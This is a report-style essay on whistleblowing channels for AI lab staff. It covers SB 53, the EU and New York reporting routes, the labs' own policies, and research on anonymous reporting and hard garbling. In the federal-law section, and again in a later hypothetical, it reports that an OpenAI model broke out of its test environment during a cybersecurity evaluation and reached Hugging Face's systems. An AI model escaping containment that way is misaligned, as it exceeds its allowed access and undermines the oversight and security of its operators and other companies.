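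That count depended on public information about training, which is often wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. "Most" suggests that at least one Claude model did pass the threshold, and a developer needs only one such model to qualify. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so it is probably a large frontier developer. Google, Meta and Microsoft also easily pass the revenue test, but Kaplan's statement is a reason to be careful about using outside estimates to decide whether they pass the computing test.

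If a lab is not covered by SB 53, its staff have no right under that law to an anonymous process or monthly updates. California's general protection still applies when they report illegal conduct, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. It may soon be clearer which labs SB 53 covers, because a New York law with the same two thresholds requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

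### The EU's two-way inbox

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Many more people can use it than can use SB 53's process. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible. Reports must concern suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, these include breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The tool has no threshold of 50 deaths, but it does not cover dangers that breach none of the act's rules.

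People who report to the EU's AI Office can remain anonymous throughout. The European Commission describes a secure inbox where they can submit documents, follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. According to Pingen, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to explain what it has done, or six in exceptional cases. It also promises encryption and restricted internal access, so only a limited number of officials should learn the name of anyone who gives it.

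For the first eight months, that confidentiality was the main protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, its general law against retaliation, did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. This coverage seems to have begun on schedule. In June 2026 the EU agreed to postpone some of the act's obligations, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says the general starting date did not change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the act on 2 August.

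The inbox may not help much outside Europe. A researcher in San Francisco may be able to use it, but European employment rules probably offer little protection to someone working for an American employer under a Californian contract. AIWI suggests that American insiders may instead qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and advises them to consult a lawyer before they make contact.

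### The companies' own channels

Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* grades companies on how open they are about these policies. A company at Level 0 says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and their outcomes. The grades don't measure the policy's quality, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a terrible one. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He did not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it.

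By December 2025, two of the six companies that AIWI grades had published a policy. OpenAI published first, in October 2024, a few months after the row over its agreements with departing employees. Transformer describes the policy as general and short on specific guarantees. It also reports that OpenAI's channels run through the legal team, which would represent the company in any dispute that followed. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of SB 53 raises the same problem with in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the person reporting. Transformer's article includes no reply from OpenAI about the legal team's role, but it reports that the company responded to the earlier criticism of its contracts by saying it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators.

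Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends protecting an anonymous reporter throughout an investigation and, if investigators know the reporter's name, keeping it from everyone else. It says that outside lawyers can provide some independence. They would be more independent than the company's legal team, but the company would still be their client. They can also strengthen the company's claim that the investigation is legally privileged, which could keep the findings from an employee who later sues.

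Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff submit anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. The policy addresses employees and board members, but outside research partners and evaluators can apparently use the channel too.

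This is more specific than a general promise not to retaliate, and AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to publish without a scandal or pressure from regulators. But the channel covers only breaches of a policy that Anthropic itself writes, so an employee cannot use it to report that the policy is too weak. Other kinds of misconduct came under internal policies that Anthropic had not published. A senior scientist is well placed to understand a technical report, but may also know the likely reporters and recognise their arguments. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic's survey response had described technical protections for confidentiality. Those protections may reduce the risk that a reporter is recognised.

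Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy or only fragments of one by December 2025. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish one. AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked in the bottom three. Microsoft appears in neither AIWI's grades nor the Future of Life Institute's comparison, so it is hard to compare with the others.

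No AI company had reached Level 2 by then, and none seems to have published usage figures since. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its system during a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The EU doesn't seem to have published figures for its tool either. Companies in other industries are more open. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published whistleblowing statistics. Such figures could show staff whether their colleagues trust a channel. But a lab with very few reports should probably publish yearly totals, because "one report in March" might prompt people to guess who wrote it.

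Secrecy about a company's whistleblowing rules can expose the people who try to learn them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. At least one former insider said managers would automatically hear if someone took training on it. At such a company, an employee who took the training before reporting would be easier to suspect when the report arrived.

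According to AIWI, three-quarters of the whistleblower award recipients in the SEC's 2021 report had first raised the problem internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures don't show how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation, because internal reporting is common and an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it never hears about. They do suggest that a reporter should take legal advice and preserve evidence before using an internal channel, even an anonymous one.

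### New York and Congress

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Any worker with relevant inside knowledge can use it anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Some of the people handling these complaints should therefore have relevant expertise.

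From 1 January 2027, the unit will mainly enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says large developers will have to register with the state and publish a safety framework. The law gives staff more violations to report, and James can sue companies that don't comply. The proposed bill also included protections for employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

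New York staff don't have to depend on those clauses, because the state's general labour law is already broader than California's. It applies to contractors and to dangers that break no law, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers significant harm to even one person. An engineer worried about a model may therefore have a much stronger claim in New York than in San Francisco.

No federal law specifically protected AI lab staff when Sayidali and colleagues, including AIWI's Koch, surveyed the proposals in August 2026. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, because private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds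 of wrongdoing.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. AIWI also wants Congress to ban employers from discouraging reports and to protect people who go public when other channels fail or the danger is imminent.

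In June 2026, Legisletter's page showed that the bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by 15 October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The amendment was therefore not yet law, so lab staff could not rely on its protections.

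Financial law may cover some cases, particularly if a lab has misled investors about its safety work. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and Debevoise identified only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership. This route also requires the employee to describe a safety problem as a violation of securities law.

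### Outside assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A worried engineer might find it easier to talk to one of these evaluators than to fill in a form.

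It is unclear whether the assessors can promise confidentiality. They can publish their findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The engineer may also lose legal protection by reporting to them. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and an outside assessor doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The law also doesn't protect the assessors themselves if they report a danger or help a government investigation. The labs could fix part of this by naming the assessors as an official channel and agreeing in writing that the assessors don't have to reveal who spoke to them.

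The table compares the channels for a reporter who wants to keep their name from their employer.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Who learns the name | Can the recipient reply to an anonymous reporter? | What protects a reporter who is identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal process | Covered employees of large developers, and probably other employees for violations | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Nobody by design, but the company may try to find out | Yes, with monthly updates | The right to sue, if the reporter had reasonable cause |
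| California's attorney general | Any employee for violations; covered employees for catastrophic risks | Violations of the law and catastrophic risks | The attorney general's office and any agency it refers the case to, if the reporter gives a name | Unclear | The right to sue, on the same condition |
| EU AI Office tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Nobody, or a limited number of officials | Yes, through the inbox | EU whistleblower law since August 2026, probably weak outside Europe |
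| New York attorney general's portal | Any worker with relevant inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal practices | Nobody, or the attorney general's office | Unclear | New York labour law, for people it covers |
| OpenAI's channels | Staff | Internal concerns | The legal team, if the reporter gives a name | Unclear | State law; the company's policy adds few specific guarantees |
| Anthropic's safety-policy channel | Employees, board members and apparently outside evaluators | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Nobody, or the officer who receives the report | Unclear | State law and the company's promise not to retaliate |
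| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Unclear without a full public policy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | State law |
| Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff who can speak to them | No announced scope for staff concerns | The assessor | Yes, if they speak in person | Possibly nothing under SB 53 |

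## Do more people speak up when part of their identity is hidden?

In a large experiment at two clothing factories in Bangladesh, more workers reported mistreatment when nobody could prove that they had complained. Leaving their team out of the record made much less difference, although the experiment could have missed a useful effect. A smaller trial tested partial anonymity with computer scientists, who have more in common with AI lab staff but risked little more than embarrassment.

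### How a threat keeps people quiet

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game with three players. At a lab, these might be a director who wants to stop misconduct, a manager who is hiding bad test results, and an engineer who knows about it. The director can order an audit but has only the engineer's report to base that decision on. The manager threatens to retaliate against the engineer if there is an audit.

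If the director orders an audit after every complaint and at no other time, an audit proves that the engineer complained. The manager can then carry out the threat only when the engineer has complained, so the engineer may keep quiet and the director would learn nothing.

The director can weaken the threat of retaliation by sometimes ordering an audit without a complaint. A manager who retaliates after every audit will then often punish someone who said nothing. The engineer has less reason to stay silent because silence no longer guarantees safety. Richter and Kusner's partly random inspections, described earlier, rely on the same idea.

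Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, apply this reasoning to a survey with yes-or-no questions. In their model, a worker with something to report gets some satisfaction from reporting it and hopes the complaint will do some good. The worker also considers how likely the answer is to leak and how badly the manager would retaliate, which depends on how sure the manager is that the worker complained. A "leak" includes legitimate follow-up, such as the firm sending a manager on a training course, because the manager may guess the reason.

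Suppose an engineer values the satisfaction of speaking up at 1 and the good it might do at 2, for a total benefit of 3. The engineer sees a 30% chance of a leak and puts the harm of being identified with certainty at 20. The expected harm is 6, so silence is the better choice. If a leaked answer would leave the manager only 36% sure that the engineer had complained, and retaliation fell in proportion, the expected harm would drop to just over 2 and speaking up would be worthwhile.

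The manager in this example may know exactly who took the survey, since plausible deniability only hides what a person said. Partial anonymity hides who said it, and a channel can offer both protections.

### Hard garbling

Hard garbling creates this deniability automatically. The survey system changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every real "yes" alone.

Imagine that an outside body asks a lab's 200 safety researchers whether a manager has pressed them to soften a test result. Twenty answer "yes" and 180 answer "no". The system switches 20% of the "no" answers, which is 36, so it records 56 people, or 28%, as saying "yes". Anyone who knows the switching rate can work backwards to the true figure:

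(0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 10%

Only 20 of the 56 recorded complaints (36%) are real. If a manager obtained the list and punished everyone on it, nearly two-thirds of those punished would not have complained. But the manager would know for certain that the other 144 people had not complained.

Hard garbling gives each person less cover when wrongdoing is more widespread. With the same switching rate, a recorded "yes" is real only 9% of the time if 2% of staff complain, but 83% of the time if half of them do. People with many fellow complainers may feel safer anyway.

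If the system makes a separate random choice for each person, it won't switch exactly 36 answers every time, so the survey's owner gets a noisier estimate. By Boudreau and colleagues' formula, the estimate for 200 researchers would typically be off by about 3.4 percentage points. For a team of 20, it would typically be off by more than ten points, which makes an estimate of 10% nearly useless.

Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by choosing exactly one person in five in advance and changing any "no" from those people to "yes". The typical error falls to about one point for the 200 researchers and 3.4 points for the team of 20. Fixing the number of people chosen weakens the protection somewhat, because if the system chose four people on a team and recorded six "yes" answers, anyone who knew the method could tell that at least two were real.

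An older method, randomised response, leaves the switching to the person answering. In one version, which dates back to Stanley Warner's work in 1965, each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. But people with nothing to report often refuse to say "yes" when they roll a 1 or 2. If enough of them refuse, almost every "yes" is true and the protection disappears. A manager could also order the whole team to answer "no". With hard garbling, that order wouldn't remove anyone's cover, because the system would still change some of those answers to "yes".

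Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared direct questions, randomised response and hard garbling in laboratory experiments. Theory predicted that randomised response would do no better than direct questions and that hard garbling would do better than both. Hard garbling did beat direct questions, but randomised response worked better than predicted. When participants in further experiments could learn from other people's behaviour, their choices moved closer to the theoretical prediction. Their 2019 working paper therefore concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for systematic use.

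The die method could still suit a single survey at a lab where staff distrust whoever is asking, because staff control the die themselves. With hard garbling, they have to believe that the system really switches answers and that nobody keeps the originals. A lab that has just punished a critic would struggle to convince them of this, so an outside organisation should run the survey.

### The garment factory experiment

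Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling on 2,245 workers at two plants owned by a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The workers averaged 6.7 years of schooling, and about four in five were women. The company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. Interviewers from a university institute phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

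The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three measures. Some workers answered directly, while others answered under hard garbling, which switched 20% of "no" answers to "yes". Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies to build rapport. Some interviewers left out the questions about the worker's production team and supervisor. The comparison group answered directly, gave their team details and had no extra conversation.

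The table shows the share of that group who reported each kind of mistreatment, followed by the estimated effect of each measure in percentage points. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors. If an interval includes zero, the effect could be due to chance.

| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
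| Effect of hard garbling | +4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | +4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) |
| Effect of building rapport | +1.1 (−2.8 to 5.1) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.0) | +1.9 (−1.7 to 5.5) |
| Effect of leaving out team details | +1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | +2.8 (−0.8 to 6.4) | +0.5 (−3.5 to 4.4) |

Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. The two harassment increases start from very small numbers, because only six or seven of the roughly 400 people in the comparison group reported each kind. Everyone who answered directly provides a steadier baseline. Compared with that baseline, hard garbling raised reports of threats from 8.7% to 13.5%, of physical harassment from 1.9% to 5.7% and of sexual harassment from 2.8% to 7.7%. Reports of threats still rose by about half, and reports of harassment roughly tripled.

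The researchers had originally planned to use a method that gives wider margins of error. Boudreau and colleagues' December 2024 slides use that method, and all three effects of hard garbling remain statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Workers had not reported most of the mistreatment through the company's existing channels. Some workers who reported mistreatment in the direct survey had also told the company. From their answers, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the company would have heard about threats from 3.7% of workers, physical harassment from 1% and sexual harassment from 1.9%. These figures are about a sixth to a quarter of those from hard garbling.

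It is less certain that deniability caused the increase. Workers under hard garbling also heard that the system made it "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were fully protected. The direct script lacked those reassurances at that point, although everyone had received a strong promise of confidentiality when they agreed to take part. Workers may have responded to the reassurances rather than the switching.

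Two checks make this less likely. Over 90% of workers in the hard garbling group correctly answered both questions about how it worked, and the effects remained when the researchers counted the rest of that group as having answered "no". Interviewers also asked all the workers directly, without the protection of hard garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just answered under hard garbling were no more likely than the others to say "yes". If the script had made them more trusting, they would probably have reported more obstruction too.

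*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further trial that should give a better answer. The researchers planned to survey 5,377 workers between late December 2025 and February 2026, giving every group reassurances that were as similar as possible. They would switch 20% of "no" answers to "yes" in one group and only 1% in another. If 10% of workers complained, 36% of recorded "yes" answers would be real in the first group and 92% in the second. Similar reporting in both groups could mean that workers value even slight deniability, or that they don't think much about the odds. The researchers say that a pilot and a separate community survey had already reproduced the main effect.

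Some of the extra reports could have been false, since ambitious workers might have used the protection to accuse supervisors whose jobs they wanted. Boudreau and colleagues checked for this by looking at workers with at least eight years of schooling, who were more likely to qualify for promotion. Hard garbling had no consistently larger effect on them than on other workers. This is reassuring, but the company had promised only to use overall results in its policies. Workers would have more reason to lie if a recorded complaint could block a supervisor's promotion.

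The researchers called workers on phone numbers from the company's records and interviewed 63% of those they tried to recruit. They never reached most of the others, probably because the numbers were out of date. Few of those who answered refused. The workers knew that the caller had their number, and they were describing something that had happened to them personally. Neither is true of an engineer who submits a warning about a model through an anonymous web form.

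### Leaving out the team

The part of the experiment most relevant to partial anonymity compares workers who gave their team and supervisor with workers who didn't. A record with a team but no name resembles a warning signed "a member of the evaluations team". If people are afraid to reveal their team, leaving it out should produce more reports.

Removing team identifiers produced no statistically significant increase in reporting, but the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial one. The estimate for physical harassment was a rise of 2.8 percentage points, which would almost triple the comparison group's rate, and the confidence intervals for all three kinds of mistreatment include effects nearly as large as those of hard garbling, or larger. Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the evidence when they write, in a conference abstract about the same experiment,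 that removing team identifiers does "not increase reporting".

Not asking workers about their team also didn't make them anonymous to the researchers, who had used a company list to choose people from each team. The interviewer phoned workers from the same list. Leaving out the question could make a leaked answer harder to trace, but a worker who suspected the caller of working for management had little reason to feel safer.

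Not asking about workers' teams may increase reporting more when combined with other protections. Workers who had hard garbling, a short rapport-building chat and no team questions reported more than the separate effects of the three measures would predict. The extra increase was statistically significant for threats but not for either kind of harassment. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, adds that building trust might matter more where people have weaker assurances of security than these workers did.

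Team details also let Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 72% of teams had at least one worker reporting threats, 40% had at least one reporting sexual harassment and 25% had at least one reporting physical harassment. The problem was too widespread to solve by firing a few bad supervisors. Without team details, the company would have known how many workers were complaining but not whether they all worked for the same few supervisors.

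The team figures also suggested that victims were isolated. Among teams with one report of sexual harassment, only 8% had a second. A service that held each complaint until somebody else made a similar one would have left most of these complaints waiting. However, the calculation covered about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53, so the sample probably missed some people who could have confirmed a complaint.

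The experiment therefore gives a lab some reason to ask which team a reporter works on, since the answer is useful and the question may not deter many people. But it doesn't show that this holds for very small teams. A worker who names their production line is still one of about 53 possible speakers, while someone who names their group within a model's evaluation team might be one of five. A lab could let reporters name their team, name a larger department or leave the question blank.

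### Asking questions under a partial identity

Soliman and colleagues studied people who are more like AI researchers. They first interviewed 20 scholars, most of whom worked on human-computer interaction, language processing or machine learning. The scholars valued the research papers others recommended on Twitter, but generally asked for recommendations in private to avoid looking ignorant.

The team then ran a month-long public trial with 13 junior scholars, 12 of them doctoral students. For two weeks, participants asked for papers through a tool called LiTweeture, which posted their questions on Twitter and Mastodon from its own account, along with whatever facts about themselves they chose to reveal. For another two weeks, they asked however they liked. Ten people completed both halves.

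Partial anonymity changed whom participants approached. With their usual methods, seven of the ten asked only friends or people they knew well, and nobody contacted an expert they had never spoken to. With LiTweeture, eight approached every expert they wanted to ask, including some they found intimidating.

Questions posted through LiTweeture received fewer recommendations, an average of 1.4 each compared with 1.8 for the usual methods. But participants contacted fewer experts through LiTweeture, 60 compared with 74. Both methods produced roughly one recommendation for every two experts contacted, even though participants knew the experts they contacted through LiTweeture less well. They rated LiTweeture's recommendations as more novel, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.6. With only ten participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

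Some answers came from senior researchers, and others came from fellow participants, whose weekly tasks included answering someone's question. Soliman and colleagues had also recruited experts who agreed in advance to be available. A user outside the study would probably have received fewer replies.

The trial can't show whether partial anonymity makes people speak up more often, because the researchers told participants to ask a question every week. It also had no fully anonymous group, so the benefits might have come mostly from hiding names rather than from showing facts about the person. Participants' comments suggest that the facts did help, since several people used them to decide which papers to recommend. But one participant trusted a suggestion less when it came from somebody with "one to five publications". An honest description can therefore weaken a message as well as strengthen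 it, which matters for a junior researcher who disagrees with a lab's leadership.

Some participants left out their university or co-authors to avoid being recognised. Another saw colleagues sharing her question and wondered why she hadn't used her real name. A few became more comfortable revealing details as the month went on. That did no harm in this setting, but an employee who revealed a little more in each message could eventually be identified.

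### Does offering anonymity suggest that speaking is dangerous?

An employer that introduces an anonymous channel may seem to admit that people who speak openly will suffer for it. Staff who would have raised a problem in a meeting might then stay quiet or switch to an anonymous form, which would leave the company with less information than before.

The garment experiment provides a little evidence against this. Everyone in the hard garbling group completed the survey after hearing about the protection, and they were no more likely than others to drop out of a second survey two weeks later. Their job satisfaction and mental health were slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The unprotected question about leave is more informative. If the talk of protection had alarmed workers, they should have been less willing to answer "yes" to this question, but they were about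 as willing as everyone else.

None of this tests what happens when an employer sets up a permanent channel. Outside researchers ran the survey, and they didn't measure whether workers later became less willing to complain to the company under their own names. A lab could measure this by counting named and anonymous reports before and after it opened a channel. If anonymous reports rose by ten and named ones fell by ten, the channel would have made reporters safer without getting more people to report.

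The signal probably also depends on why the channel exists. An anonymous form that appears a week after a critic loses their job will look like an admission that speaking up is risky. Staff can infer almost nothing about their own company from a channel that California's SB 53 requires of every large developer. Giving all new staff the same instructions when they join would help for the same reason. At a lab with a history of punishing critics, staff already know that speaking up can be risky, so the channel would be unlikely to frighten them much more.

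### What would differ at an AI lab?

Lab staff are highly paid and can often find another job, so dismissal threatens them less than it threatens a garment worker. That alone should make them more willing to speak up, so anonymity should make less difference. But they may have valuable equity at stake, and they work in a small field where their next employer can learn of a reputation for disloyalty. A worried researcher can also resign quietly and take a job elsewhere instead of reporting, and a safer reporting channel won't necessarily change that decision.

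People who report problems at AI labs will usually be witnesses rather than direct victims. Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses to harassment face the same risk of retaliation as victims but may gain less from reporting it. The same may be true of an engineer who sees a colleague hide a test result. Reducing the risk of retaliation may not be enough to get the engineer to speak up if they doubt that a report will change anything.

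Uncertainty is another obstacle that anonymity doesn't remove. Unlike a worker whose supervisor hit them, a researcher with a strange test result may not know whether it is a serious warning or a fault in the test, and may stay quiet for fear of being wrong. Hiding their name would reduce the embarrassment of a mistake, much as it did for Soliman and colleagues' participants, but consulting a knowledgeable person in confidence might help more.

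Hard garbling suits simple questions put to all lab staff, such as "Has anyone asked you to leave a result out of a safety report?" It can't protect a written account of how a model escaped its test environment, because a computer can't credibly invent the same account for colleagues who saw nothing. The best use would be a regular survey run by a regulator or an outside assessor, with a separate two-way anonymous inbox for details.

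Repeating such a survey can reveal who has a complaint. Suppose 10% of staff have a lasting complaint and the system randomly chooses whose answers to switch each time. Someone with one recorded "yes" has a 36% chance of actually having the complaint, but someone with three in a row has a 93% chance. Anyone who obtained all three sets of linked answers could identify most of the people with the complaint with some confidence. The system could prevent this by switching the same people's answers every time, or by never linking answers across surveys.

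The response also has to allow for false positives. VoxDev suggests giving a manager implicated by a garbled report training or a more thorough annual review, and investigating further before any dismissal. A lab might similarly have another team repeat a disputed safety test. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model supports starting with mild responses like these and enough noise that people are willing to complain, then making the consequences more serious only while keeping the same level of protection. If a lab began by firing a manager over a few recorded complaints, other managers would have a strong reason to find out who had made them.

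## Are anonymous reports accurate, and do recipients act on them?

At a typical company, investigators confirm about a third of the anonymous reports they resolve and half of the named ones. Anonymity itself probably causes only part of that difference, because people often withhold their names when they report things that are hard to prove. In experiments, professional investigators rate anonymous reporters as somewhat less credible than named ones. But in one experiment, 301 compliance and accounting professionals budgeted almost as much money to investigate an anonymous report as a named one.

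### What hotline records show

The largest set of records is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and reporting software to these organisations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such systems work. Its products include the tool behind Anthropic's anonymous channel. Most of the report's figures are medians of the organisations' individual rates, which keeps a few very large employers from dominating the results.

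At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Across all reports, the share was about 28%, calculated from the figures for 24 types of report. The organisations with the most reports probably lower the overall share, because they tend to record complaints that staff make in person as well as those made online or by phone.

A report counts as substantiated if an investigation finds it wholly or partly correct. The median substantiation rate was 44% overall, 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Suppose an organisation matches these medians and reaches a verdict on 100 reports, 55 anonymous and 45 named. It would confirm about 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of the named ones. If it discarded the anonymous reports, it would miss nearly half of the problems it could have confirmed, unless the people who made them were willing to report again under their own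 names.

The 34% figure probably overstates the share of anonymous reports that investigators confirm, because it leaves out cases they closed for lack of information. Anonymous cases seem more likely to end that way, since investigators may have nobody to ask for details. If 20 of every 100 anonymous cases ended that way, investigators would have confirmed only about 27 of the 100.

Most anonymous reporters never return to the reporting system. At the median organisation, 31% of anonymous reports had an author who returned at least once, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. The share who answered a question may be lower, because someone who logged in only to read a message would presumably count as returning. The return rate was below 9% at one in ten organisations and above 53% at another one in ten. Employers may therefore be able to influence it, for example by telling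 reporters when to check for questions. The monthly updates that SB 53 requires would give lab staff a reason to log in again.

### Why are named reports confirmed more often?

People are more likely to report anonymously on some subjects than others, and allegations about some subjects are much easier to prove. The table gives NAVEX's figures for all the organisations' reports pooled.

| Type of report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
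|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

Even if investigators confirmed anonymous and named reports of each type at that type's overall rate, this pattern would lead them to confirm about 49% of anonymous reports and 54% of named ones. The subject of the report therefore seems to explain roughly five points of the 16-point gap, although this estimate is approximate because it compares pooled figures with medians.

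The way a report arrives may matter more. Organisations substantiate 60% of the reports that staff make outside the website and phone line, usually in person, and only 3% of these reports are anonymous. A manager who writes up a conversation has probably already decided that the complaint is plausible. Online reports are more often anonymous than phone reports (71% against 50%), but also more often substantiated (39% against 33%). Combining these rates with the share of reports that arrive by each route, given in NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), suggests that differences between channels could account for as much as nine of the 16 points. This effect overlaps with the effect of subject, so the two can't simply be added.

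Comparisons between groups of organisations don't settle whether anonymous reports are less likely to be substantiated. About 60% of reports to organisations based in Europe, Asia-Pacific and South America are anonymous, compared with 52% in North America, yet substantiation rates are between 41% and 45% in all four regions. When organisations are grouped by size, those with 2,500 to 9,999 employees have both the most anonymous reports and the lowest substantiation rates. Some of the larger AI labs fall into that range.

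The records also don't show how senior the accused person was or how much evidence came with the report, and both could matter a great deal. An engineer who accuses a vice-president has more reason to stay anonymous than one who accuses a colleague, and the vice-president is better placed to obstruct an investigation. An anonymous reporter may also leave out a document because only three people had a copy. Anonymity then makes the report harder to confirm, but the reporter would probably have stayed silent without it.

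Each of these rates depends on organisations judging reports about themselves. Companies substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, even though most complainants gave their names. Some complainants were surely wrong about why they lost a promotion, but motive is also hard to prove, and a company that confirms retaliation is admitting to something it could be sued for. A lab investigating a claim that it hid a dangerous test result would have a similar conflict of interest.

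An AI incident report should be easier to confirm than most hotline complaints, because logs may show, for example, that a model escaped its test environment. The best guide to how often such reports would be confirmed is probably the rate for product safety and health and safety complaints. An accusation that a manager pressed staff to soften a result is more like a harassment complaint, which often comes down to one person's word against another's. Hotline records are no guide to dissent, because an investigation can't confirm an opinion.

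### Secondhand reports

Anonymous reporters at a lab will sometimes pass on what a colleague told them. Recipients often distrust such reports. In 2019 President Trump dismissed a whistleblower's complaint about one of his phone calls because it relied on secondhand information. An earlier version of the US intelligence inspector general's complaint form had required firsthand knowledge.

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found the opposite pattern in more than two million NAVEX reports to over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one, they write in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They suggest that people seldom bother to report someone else's petty grievance, and note that people with direct knowledge may have taken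 part in the wrongdoing and be afraid to come forward.

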